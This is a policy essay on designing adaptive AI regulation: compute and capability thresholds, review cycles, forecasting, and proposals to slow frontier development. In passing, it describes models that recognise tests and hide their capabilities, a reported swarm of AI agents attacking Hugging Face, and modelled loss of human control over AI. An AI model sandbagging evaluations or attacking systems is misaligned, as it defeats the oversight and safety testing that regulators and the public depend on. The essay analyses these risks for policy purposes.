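In 1977 Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to review each of its main air-quality standards every five years. The agency was often late, and began several reviews only after somebody sued, but the reviews changed what it measured as well as the permitted amount. The early standard for airborne particles covered all visible smoke. When research linked illness to smaller particles, the agency switched to those under 10 micrometres, and later to those under 2.5. A compute threshold needs the same kind of change, because a threshold based on training operations leaves out the compute used for inference,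 whatever number is chosen.

Congress had also paid for a ten-year research programme aimed at the coming reviews, so officials had new evidence to consider. In all five programmes, the people who assessed the evidence were separate from those who decided on the rule. None of the agencies had asked for this arrangement. Officials told McCray and colleagues that they had little money for reopening old rules and feared that changing course would look weak. Companies did not push for reviews either, perhaps because they care more about keeping rules stable than improving them.

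A five-year review cycle is far too long for AI, because METR's time horizon would double almost 17 times between reviews at its current rate. Even a yearly cycle allows tenfold growth. An event could trigger the review instead, such as a model below the threshold matching the models above it on a standard set of tests. Under that rule, R1 would have triggered a review within weeks.

Sunset clauses put more pressure on legislators, because the rule expires unless they renew it. Congress set sixteen surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made fourteen of them permanent in a single law. A sunset can also fall in the middle of an unrelated dispute. The law that protects American companies when they share information about cyberattacks expired on 30 September 2025, just as a budget fight shut down the government, and Congress took six weeks to revive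 it. When the controller fails to act, a sunset on a safety rule leaves the process with no control, whereas the hazardous-waste defaults of the 1980s made the process safer.

### Which way should an index point?

A threshold tied to an index can change without anyone having to decide on a new figure. American merger law works this way. Companies must notify the government of deals above a certain value, and since 2005 officials have adjusted that value each year, usually upwards, in line with the size of the economy. It started at $50 million and had reached $126.4 million by 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the AI Act allows updates to its threshold but has no such formula for making them.

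Kumar and Manning tested a threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, so it rises as training runs grow. They forecast that it would cover a nearly constant number of models, with a median of 14 to 16 a year through 2028. A regulator could plan its staffing around that, although the 90 per cent interval runs from 6 to 35.

But a threshold that follows the frontier stops covering models once they fall behind it. Suppose 10²⁵ operations are just enough to train a model that can help a novice make a weapon, and the largest training run uses ten times as many. Training runs have grown four to five times a year, so the indexed threshold rises at the same rate. Meanwhile, better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for the dangerous capability, in this example at the rate implied by GPT-4 and R1.

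| Years later | Threshold that follows the frontier | Computing power needed for the dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 2.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 9.1 × 10²⁶ | 5.3 × 10²³ |

After three years, the rising and falling thresholds differ by a factor of about 1,700. A regulator that wants to learn about the newest models should let its threshold rise, and one that wants to keep a particular danger in check should let it fall. The EU defines systemic risk partly by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours a rising threshold. A falling threshold suits weapons risks, because the danger of a weapon does not depend on what other models can do.

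Indexing the threshold to the largest training run also assumes that the best models use the most computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing power than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because the company focused on later stages of training. If the earlier trend had continued, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ operations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. A formula based on that trend would have raised the threshold just as the computing power used to train OpenAI's flagship model fell.

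*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions a possible correction, "effective compute", which counts an algorithm that needs half the operations as a doubling of computing power. This addresses the right problem, but somebody has to estimate how much computation each year's algorithms have saved. Developers keep many of their improvements secret, so the index would again depend on expert judgement.

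### Triggers tied to what a model can do

Regulators could write the capability itself into the rule instead of a proxy. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must delay release or further development until safeguards Y are in place. Karnofsky worked on the idea with METR in 2023, the year the first companies published such policies. He is married to the president of Anthropic, one of those companies, and discloses a financial interest in it and in OpenAI.

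In Karnofsky's main example, the "tripwire" is the ability to talk a person with no special expertise through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. He suggests a threshold of a more than 10 per cent chance of success for someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months. A developer whose model could do this would have to make sure that determined users could not get the advice and that terrorists could not steal the model. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) later proposed six capabilities of this sort.

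Conditional commitments have a political advantage. People who expect the capability next year and people who never expect it can agree on the same commitment, because it requires little until the trigger is met. They also don't need to forecast the date, because they settle the response beforehand and it takes effect only if the capability arrives.

Companies have already acted on these triggers. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards its policy required for models that could help make such weapons, because its tests could not rule out that the model had reached that level. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did the same that year, and that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks. Anthropic's safeguards took effect on the day of release, years before any legislature would have required them.

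These rules belong to the companies, though, which can change them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote in 2026 that each of the three leading developers had walked back or worked around its own safety commitments during the previous two years. Karnofsky had already warned in 2024 that voluntary commitments would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He wanted regulators to take over the commitments that proved practical.

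Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that if a law applies only once a developer finds a dangerous capability, the developer has a reason not to look for one. The law would therefore have to require testing regardless of the expected results. Triggers also work only for dangers that someone has anticipated, and Karnofsky accepts that they suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up from many small incidents.

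### How early should a trigger fire?

Nobody can run the ideal test for Karnofsky's tripwire, because it would involve letting novices build weapons. Developers use easier tests instead, such as laboratory tasks with a harmless microbe or questions that an expert could answer. A model that fails these tests is probably far from the tripwire, but one that passes may or may not be close. Companies therefore leave a buffer by acting when a model seems to be approaching the tripwire.

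The size of the buffer can be worked out for a measure like METR's time horizon. Suppose a rule requires safeguards for any model with a true horizon of 24 hours. METR's 95 per cent interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If errors on a logarithmic scale follow a bell curve of that width, their standard deviation is

*σ = ln(66/5.3) / 3.92 ≈ 0.64*

To keep the chance of missing a model at 24 hours to 5 per cent or less, the regulator must divide the trigger by *e^(1.645σ)*, or about 2.9, which lowers it to roughly 8 hours. At METR's current rate, models reach 8 hours about five and a half months before they reach 24.

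If a developer also needs six months to build safeguards, the horizon grows another 3.2 times in that time, and the trigger has to drop to 2.6 hours, about GPT-5's horizon in August 2025. A rule meant for models that can do a full day's work would have started to apply when the best model could do only a morning's work, and many developers would have had to add safeguards to models that did not need them. If METR could halve the measurement error, the buffer for it would shrink from a factor of 2.9 to 1.7, making the rule more accurate and reducing the number of developers who have to add unnecessary safeguards.

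Noisy test results also make it hard to decide when to lift safeguards. A thermostat with a single setting of 20 degrees would keep switching the heater on and off, so manufacturers give it two settings, perhaps on at 19 and off at 21. A rule could similarly require safeguards at 8 hours and lift them only if later tests put the model below 4 hours.

### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI software as a medical device if it diagnoses disease or guides treatment. A manufacturer normally has to apply again before it makes a significant change, and the FDA aims to decide on the most common kind of application within 90 days. This process suits a hip implant better than software that improves with every batch of data. In December 2022 Congress allowed the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The plan lists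 the changes the manufacturer expects to make, the method and pass mark for testing each one, and an assessment of the risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan.

A plan for an intensive-care monitor, for example, might let the manufacturer retrain the software to give fewer false alarms, as long as the monitor still catches as many emergencies. The manufacturer would need a new review to claim that the monitor could predict emergencies.

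A leading AI developer releases a new model about every two and a half months, so a regulator that spent 90 days reviewing each one would never catch up. Under a change plan, the regulator could let through updates that pass the same safety tests with the same safeguards, and fully review only the rest. Such a plan is harder to write for a language model, which has thousands of uses, than for a monitor with one intended use. Developers often discover what a new model can do only after training it, so they cannot list every change in advance.

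Small changes can also add up. If a plan exempts from review any update that raises a capability by no more than 10 per cent, twenty such updates can raise it almost sevenfold. The plan therefore has to compare each version with the one the regulator approved rather than with the previous version.

*Lessons of the Past* (Oye, 2016) describes a related approach for medicines called adaptive licensing. The regulator approves a drug earlier but only for the patients most likely to benefit, monitors them closely, and then widens or narrows the licence. An AI model could similarly start with a few hundred vetted users. Unlike a change plan, this approach produces evidence from real use, but it needs a regulator that can interpret that evidence quickly.

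### Rules that name outcomes or companies

A law against causing mass casualties does not go out of date when developers find a better algorithm. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as mass casualties or damage above $500 million. But someone has to decide what reasonable care means for a new kind of model, and until then developers have to guess.

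A general rule applies from the first day, but much of the delay then comes from the courts and standards bodies. American workplace law shows how long this can take. Since 1970 it has required employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury, and inspectors rely on this general duty when no specific standard exists. When a roofer collapsed on a hot roof in Ohio in 2012 and later died, there was no specific standard on heat, so the safety agency fined the employer under the general duty. In 2019 the commission that hears such appeals dismissed the case because the agency had not proved it.

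Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to regulate companies instead of models. In their sample text, the duties apply to any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI, which they expected in 2025 to cover five to ten American firms. They compare this with finance, where products change quickly and regulators supervise the whole bank. Some risks also don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful algorithm, or run together hundreds of small models that each fall below a compute threshold.

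Their claim that companies change more slowly than models fits the little data available. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. That is growth by a factor of 1.8, while the computing power used in training runs has grown by a factor of four to five a year. A company spending that far above the rule's threshold also cannot avoid the rule by trimming its budget.

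DeepSeek might also escape this rule. It put the cost of the final training run behind R1 at under $6 million, and its full research budget, though surely many times that, could have been below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan would accept this because they want to spare small companies and focus on the frontier, but a regulator worried about a particular danger could not accept it.

Thresholds based on company size also need updating, and companies lobby over them. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required stricter supervision of banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018, after years of lobbying by mid-sized banks, it raised the main threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which was below the new threshold with about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023. California's SB 53 combines a company-size threshold with a compute threshold. Its strictest duties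 apply only to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, so a company below either threshold avoids them.

### Acting on a forecast

All these designs react to something that has already happened. In 1957 Otto Smith, an engineer at Berkeley, showed how to combine feedback with feedforward, which means acting on a forecast. His method, the Smith predictor, uses a model of the process to estimate what the delayed reports do not yet show.

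Take the regulator from the simple control loop, which removes a tenth of the reported deviation each month but sees reports that are *L* months old. It can estimate the present deviation as

*estimate = x(t − L) − (everything it has removed since then)*

and respond to the estimate. With a 20-month delay, the regulator that trusted its old reports produced ever wider swings. With the predictor, a deviation of 100 falls to 37 after ten months and 14 after twenty, exactly as if there were no delay. A player in the beer game who remembers the beer already on its way is doing the same calculation.

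The method depends on how well the model predicts a rule's strength. If the rule is weaker than expected, the deviation still disappears, but more slowly. If the rule is up to twice as strong as expected, the swings don't grow. At three times the expected strength, they grow once the delay exceeds about 12 months.

A process that grows on its own is less forgiving, because the regulator must also predict the growth. If the true doubling time is *D* and the regulator believes it is *D′*, the regulator's estimate is too low by a factor of

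*2^(L/D − L/D′)*

The table shows the error for a regulator that expects METR's older doubling time of seven months when the true one is 3.6.

| Delay | Growth the regulator expects | Actual growth | Estimate too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | ×1.5 | ×2.2 | 1.5 |
| 12 months | ×3.3 | ×10 | 3.1 |
| 24 months | ×11 | ×100 | 9.4 |
| 48 months | ×120 | ×10,000 | 89 |

A forecast can therefore make up for a short delay, but the same error makes it nearly useless over four years, so forecasting does not replace faster regulation.

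### How good are the forecasts?

Forecasters made the mistake of confusing the old trend with the new one. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated the pace of progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

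Some of the misses were large. Most forecasters expected METR's stricter horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted a score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, of 32 per cent by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. Models reached 94 per cent in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026.

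Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he and others often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster progress did last, which made those forecasts too low, and averaging many forecasts does not correct an error they share.

Forecasts have been more accurate over shorter periods. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, made about a year ahead, was 40 per cent, against an actual 40.7. The large exception was a cybersecurity benchmark, where the forecast was 20 points too low. Regulators most need to avoid such errors in areas like cybersecurity. Forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment, which would have been useful to a regulator concerned with jobs.

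It would be a mistake to correct for all this by assuming the fastest scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own well-known scenario of very rapid progress and found that actual progress had been about 65 per cent as fast, a figure they later raised to 75. A regulator that had followed the scenario would have acted early, although for a permanent harm that is a less serious error than acting late.

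*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. It lists conditional questions, about what will happen if something else does, among the challenges that remain. A Smith predictor depends most on conditional forecasts, because it has to predict the effects of the regulator's own rule.

### Gaming the trigger

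French labour law adds a long list of duties once a company has 50 employees, and many more French companies have 49 employees than 50. AI developers can likewise stay just below a computing-power threshold, and they have more latitude in what they count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count failed training runs, or the computing power it used to generate training data. Such questions mattered little when the first stage of training took about 99 per cent of the total computing power, but by 2025 the later stages took an estimated 10 to 20 per cent. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that leaving out repeated computations and abandoned branches of development would let developers hide substantial parts of their work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that no government has an independent technical means of checking the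 numbers developers report.

A developer can evade a capability trigger by testing half-heartedly, and a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do even if nobody told it to. Karnofsky proposes that skilled people try hard to get the best performance out of a model before anyone concludes that it is safe. The regulator could also use several triggers, any one of which would bring a model under the rules. To escape regulation, a developer would then have to keep its computing power, spending and test scores all low, but the rules would also cover a larger number of harmless models.

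Regulators could monitor models in use instead of in training. Ansari assesses twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or limiting what a running model does, and judges that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. But this assessment assumes that the company cooperates. None of the twenty is adequate against a government that runs a model and wants to hide it, and anyone who can retrain a model can remove the controls inside it.

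### Who can override an automatic change?

An automatic rule will sometimes produce a bad result, such as halting a harmless model because of a faulty test. The error may last for years if only a new law can override the rule, but if one official can override it at will, companies will focus on lobbying that official.

A 1997 US law set a formula that automatically cut Medicare's fees to doctors whenever spending exceeded a target. Congress allowed one cut in 2002, then overrode the formula 17 times and repealed it in 2015. The formula carried past overspending forward, so each override made the next cut bigger. The cut due was about 4 per cent in 2003 and 21 per cent by 2015, which no legislator could have allowed. Control engineers call this windup, which happens when a controller that responds to accumulated error is prevented from acting and the error keeps accumulating. An AI threshold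 with several postponed adjustments still due would be just as hard to switch back on.

Karnofsky suggests that companies' early commitments include an escape clause that releases a developer if a rival that ignores the rules is about to build something more capable. That may be realistic, but the developer would decide for itself whether the clause applies, and it could nearly always point to a rival. At the other extreme, ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models on criteria it had not specified. Under that arrangement, government discretion replaces rules entirely, and developers cannot prepare for its decisions.

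A law could let the regulator suspend a trigger immediately if it publishes its reasons, but only for 60 days unless the legislature agrees to more. Tightening could be easier than loosening where the harm is permanent, and harder where it is not. When a suspension ends, the rule should restart from current measurements instead of making up for the changes it missed. Otherwise, those changes will accumulate, as they did under the Medicare formula.

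## Should AI development be slowed to match the regulator?

Delegated authority and adaptive rules can both shorten control latency, *L*. But the growth factor *2^(L/D)* depends only on the ratio of *L* to the doubling time *D*, so doubling *D* reduces it as much as halving *L*. If governments cannot act faster, they could try to slow AI development instead. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed for such a slowdown, which they called "pacing the frontier".

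### What the proposals would do

A week later, *How to pace the US frontier*, from the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, suggested four ways to do it within the United States. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to run existing models for customers. The second sets minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for safety research, which leaves 5 per cent for making models more capable. Under the third, companies could use AI in their own AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. Under the fourth, outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would cap it, perhaps at 1 per cent a month.

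The group admits that this cap is enormously high, since American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. It chose the figure based on what it thinks the United States could achieve alone. The group would start strict pacing once AI can fully automate software engineering, a milestone it calls Automated Coder. Its members' median forecasts for this milestone range from 2027 to 2030, though some members would start strict pacing now.

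The group's longer plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Semafor describes it as a call for the United States and China to temporarily pause frontier research together.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive writes that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because people could learn little about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones of the time (Amodei, 2026). He now thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment research. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much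 of the internet.

His plan has three steps: placing outside evaluators inside each company, coordinating among democratic countries, and then coordinating with authoritarian ones. The first step has gone furthest. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and the White House accord with AI companies recommends something similar.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added an outline for legislation. It includes a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI, which would make developers wait before using a much stronger new model to build the next one. The proposed legal wait is 60 to 90 days, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself will wait 14 days, as an experiment, and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.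 Amodei would also block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", as quoted in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

### Speed limits when nobody knows the danger

In *Technology Speed Limits*, the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model what a good speed limit would look like when nobody knows at first whether a technology is beneficial or harmful. Society can learn by doing, which means scaling the technology up and seeing what happens, at the risk of scaling up something harmful. It can also learn by waiting, which means holding the technology at its present scale so that side effects have time to appear, though people go without some benefits in the meantime. Their 2024 model included only learning by doing, and in it a fixed quota or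 deadline for development protected society where a tax could fail.

A company chooses the scale in each period. It knows at least as much as the regulator, and it cares less about harm, relative to benefits, than society does. An adaptive speed limit caps the scale in each period, and the regulator revises the cap as it learns. The company may choose any scale up to the cap and pays no tax. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information.

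Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the speed limit gives an "optimal worst-case guarantee", meaning that no other policy has a better worst case. A policy's worst case is the worst outcome for society across everything a company might privately know and every degree of disregard for harm that the model allows.

Suppose, for example, that deploying a system is worth 10 to society if it is safe and −20 if it is harmful, while the company gains 10 if it is safe and loses 5 if it is harmful. Society should deploy the system if the chance that it is safe is above two-thirds, but the company wants to deploy it if the chance is above one-third. The regulator puts the chance at 70 per cent, so deployment is worth 7 − 6 = 1 to society on average, and the cap allows it.

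If the company knows nothing more than the regulator, society gets an average of 1. No policy can guarantee more, because the company might always be of this kind. Suppose instead that the company runs private tests, which leave it 80 per cent confident four times out of five and 30 per cent confident otherwise. At 30 per cent it holds back voluntarily, and society's average rises to 0.8 × (8 − 4) = 3.2. Because the company cares less about harm than society does, any risk that makes the company hold back should also make society want it to. The company's private knowledge can therefore only improve on the regulator's plan. Most of the proof deals with companies that hold back today to keep the option of stopping later.

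The second theorem shows that, with a finite number of possible scales, the plain speed limit is the only time-consistent policy with the best guarantee against both unknown information and unknown preferences. A policy is time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, the regulator has no alternative from that point on that does at least as well against every possible company and better against some. Adding a payment for companies that scale all the way up to the cap would leave the guarantee unchanged, but the regulator would later want to cancel the payment because it discourages companies from stopping when they see bad news.

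This makes a speed limit more credible than a policy the regulator will later want to abandon, but only while the regulator's aims stay the same. An election can change those aims, as it did before President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI.

The model also assumes that a company can never reduce the scale of a technology. That fits AI models whose parameters anyone can download, but a developer can switch off an AI model that runs only on its own computers. The model assumes perfect enforcement too, because breaking the cap carries an infinite penalty. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how anyone would monitor them.

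The model's biggest problem for a slow regulator is that it has no control latency. The cap in each period uses everything the regulator has learned by then. A regulator that needs two years to change a cap would have to base it on two-year-old knowledge, so its "adaptive" limit would be closer to a fixed quota. Waiting could still help such a regulator if a harmful technology can become safe over time, as researchers find remedies and governments adapt their laws. Koh and Sanguanmoo say their result also holds in that case.

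### Can a regulator promise both safety and speed?

Proposals to pace AI development tend to include both a risk ceiling and a development deadline. The ceiling limits the monthly risk of catastrophe. To keep a rival from taking the lead, the deadline limits how many months late any advance may arrive. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can meet both limits. The answer depends on how much safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

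In Gan's model a developer divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and the danger per month is

*hazard = (h + k·v) · e^(−S)*

Here *h* is the danger of having the current model in the world for a month, *k* is the danger of each step to a stronger model, *v* is the speed of those steps, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard.

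The scenario runs from the Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which takes 18 months at full speed. The deadline allows 12 more months, so development can take up to 30 months. Without any safety knowledge, just having the final model in the world would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling permits, so safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. If all computing power goes to safety research, each halving takes about 2.9 months, and the total, calculated from unrounded figures, is 17.2 months.

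That fits within 30 months, but if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, 30 months is too short and no rule can meet both promises. The margin is smaller than it looks because the developer also needs some computing power to develop the models.

Gan therefore constructs a policy under which the developer does only safety research for the first year. The developer's computing power doubles every six months, so after that year it can carry out the same development as in Gan's full-speed scenario with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It puts the rest into safety research. The policy fulfils both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At that minimum, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent in the full-speed scenario. At the assumed productivity, it is 2 per cent.

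Gan took the 75 per cent risk from the AI Futures Project's judgements, along with the 18 months, the year of delay and the number of companies. The productivity of safety research comes from the group's judgement that good regulation could cut the risk to about 40 per cent. Gan chose other inputs for illustration, such as how much more research a stronger model can do. Forecasters disagree widely about the risk, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 per cent for similar outcomes. The productivity requirements stay the same at lower risks, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. The scenario therefore works best as a check on whether a set of beliefs is consistent. For example, someone who shares the AI Futures Project's other beliefs but thinks safety research is half as productive should not promise both this ceiling and this deadline.

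The ceiling is also weaker than it sounds. It allows a hazard of about 4.9 per cent a month for all companies together, and 30 months at that level would produce a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan's policy does much better only because the hazard stays far below the ceiling most of the time.

### Why slowing down can add danger

Having a model in the world carries some danger, which accumulates every month. Each step to a stronger model adds more danger, and in Gan's scenario the amount added is the same however long the step takes. Slowing down therefore adds months of exposure to existing models without making the steps any safer.

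Suppose that existing models carry a hazard of 1 per cent a month and that the steps to the next level add 10 per cent in total. The hazards add up to 20 per cent if the steps take ten months and 30 per cent if they take twenty. Safety research would have to reduce the hazard by a third on average just to make up for the slower pace.

Gan compares six rules based on the proposals. The last column of the table shows what happens in the scenario if safety research achieves nothing.

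| Rule | What inspectors must check | Effect on the chance of catastrophe if safety research achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, with all computing power for customers | That nobody trains or improves models | Down 5 points if a year's pause starts at once; up if it starts after about month 13 |
| Pause, with capability research moved to safety | That the "safety" work really is safety work | Same |
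| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | How developers classify their computing power | Up 5 points |
| Only older models for capability research | Which model does the research | Up 17 points |
| Minimum share for safety, taken from customers | How developers classify their computing power | None |
| Risk ceiling | The hazard itself | Development never reaches the final level |

In Gan's model, an early pause helps even without any safety progress because computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the developer later spends less time in the most dangerous stages. But Gan assumes that moving twice as fast makes each month's steps only twice as dangerous. If the danger rises more steeply with speed, the faster development after a pause could cancel the benefit.

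The first five rules fix the pace or the use of computing power, so the risk depends on how productive safety research is. A ceiling fixes the risk and lets the delay vary. If safety research were half as productive as assumed, Gan's version of the ceiling would delay development by 25 months instead of 12. A slow regulator can write a rule about computing power in advance, but a ceiling requires assessors who can measure a changing hazard each month.

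The timing of a pause matters even more. In the scenario, capability rises slowly at first, and three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. An early pause therefore exposes people to weak models while protecting them from strong ones. If the developer resumes its old pace afterwards, a pause that moves capability research to safety reduces the risk only if it starts before about month 17. A pause that gives everything to customers must start before about month 15. A late pause leaves people exposed to an already dangerous model, when little future danger remains for new knowledge to reduce.

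A regulator might reduce the risk of catastrophe slightly by waiting before it pauses AI development. If stronger models make safety research three times as productive, and half of what researchers learn early becomes useless later, the best time to start a year-long pause is month 9. Starting then leaves a 27 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 per cent if the pause starts at once.

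Control latency can therefore make a slowdown come too late, just as it can an ordinary rule. If a legislature started drafting a pause at the Automated Coder milestone and took 39 months to pass it, as the EU did with the AI Act, the pause would start after the scenario had ended. Passing it in eight months, the time the Digital Omnibus took, would be quick enough. A slower legislature would have to pass the law beforehand, with a trigger that starts the pause.

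### Would rivals slow down too?

If American companies slow down and Chinese companies don't, the United States may give up its lead without making anyone safer. The AI Futures Project estimates that lead at four to eight months. But it thinks a Chinese developer would need longer than that, about a year, to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and use American algorithms. The United States could speed up again if China came close. The group also points out that American companies cannot yet protect their models from a foreign government, so developing stronger models quickly could give China access to them. If companies used a slowdown to improve security, the American lead might increase.

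The security argument is persuasive, but the one-year estimate is based on a guess about how much Chinese developers depend on American work. If they depend on it less, there is less time for a slowdown. The group says domestic pacing could provide at most a year or so, while an international agreement could provide years or decades. Such an agreement would take longer to reach, and both governments would have to trust the checks on compliance.

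American companies also compete with one another. Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial when the companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so no company can slow down much on its own. He also says that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

Amodei opposes a full pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states would then build powerful AI first. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks anything less than a full pause is too little. His *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver has to stop, not just slow down a little.

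### What would people lose?

A slowdown also delays any benefits of stronger models. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medical research as much as Amodei expects, each year of delay could lead to many deaths that earlier cures would have prevented.

Gan measures a narrower loss, the value of AI services to customers. Under the policy that spends all spare computing power on safety research, customers lose 13 per cent of that value over five years, including all of it in the first two. If the regulator can rule out safety research being less productive than assumed, another policy reduces the five-year loss to 4.1 per cent but leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 2 per cent. Better evidence about safety research would therefore be very valuable to customers as well as regulators.

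Slowing AI development need not take current services away. In Gan's scenario, customers get 45 per cent of computing power when development runs at full speed, so the AI Futures Project's minimum of 70 per cent would give them more than they have now. They would wait longer for better models. That delay is worth accepting if the danger is anywhere near the group's estimate, but much harder to justify if the danger is a tenth of that.

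### Could anyone check?

A company required to use a quarter of its computing power for safety research has an incentive to relabel its capability research as safety research. The AI Futures Project doubts that regulators could tell the two apart, since much research is both. It proposes making companies publish the results and, with a few exceptions, the code. A company that mislabelled capability research would then be paying for work its competitors could use. But companies may keep their best methods out of research they have to publish, which would make the safety work less useful. The group suggests starting with a share of about 5 per cent, small enough that little is lost if companies misuse all of it.

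Other loopholes are harder to close. A company could generate training data before a pause begins, or pay an outside firm to generate it using computing power reserved for customers. The group would ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' conversations, and would put auditors inside each company. Whistleblowers might be enough if penalties were severe.

These measures seem workable for a handful of large companies within one country. Under an agreement between countries, a government could hide computing power from inspectors, and the AI Futures Project thinks checks would need new hardware.

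### Would governments use the time well?

A regulator given more time may take longer. The EU's standards bodies missed their original deadline for high-risk AI standards, then missed the later one the EU gave them. The first standard took 41 months, so slowing AI development by a year would have offset less than a third of that time.

The extra exposure can make a slowdown worse than no slowdown if the time gained produces neither safety knowledge nor working rules. Governments can reduce this risk by deciding beforehand how to use the time. The AI Futures Project wants trials of minimum requirements for safety research and of embedded auditors to start now, before strict pacing begins. The Noahpinion blog article *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* expresses less certainty that automated AI research will be dangerous, but also recommends preparation, partly because a public backlash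 could otherwise lead to badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on data centres.

People also disagree about who should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. A slowdown can protect the leader from its competitors, which is a good reason to distrust a pace that companies agree among themselves, but has little bearing on whether AI should develop more slowly. The AI Futures Project warns that public control could also be abused, because a government could use subjective risk estimates to punish a company it dislikes. That is harder to do with a rule that applies the same computing shares to everyone.

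### How much slowing would be enough?

If a harm feeds its own growth, no controller with a fixed linear response can guarantee stability once the delay may exceed about 2.9 doubling times, and comfortable control requires a delay of less than half a doubling time. These limits also determine how much AI development would need to slow for each regulator. The table assumes that the harm grows as fast as METR's time horizon, doubling every 3.6 months, and that it slows by the same factor as AI development.

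| Control latency | Slowdown needed to reach the hard limit | Slowdown needed for comfortable control |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | None | 2.3-fold |
| 8 months | None | 4.7-fold |
| 24 months | 2.3-fold | 14-fold |
| 48 months | 4.6-fold | 28-fold |
| 80 months | 7.7-fold | 47-fold |

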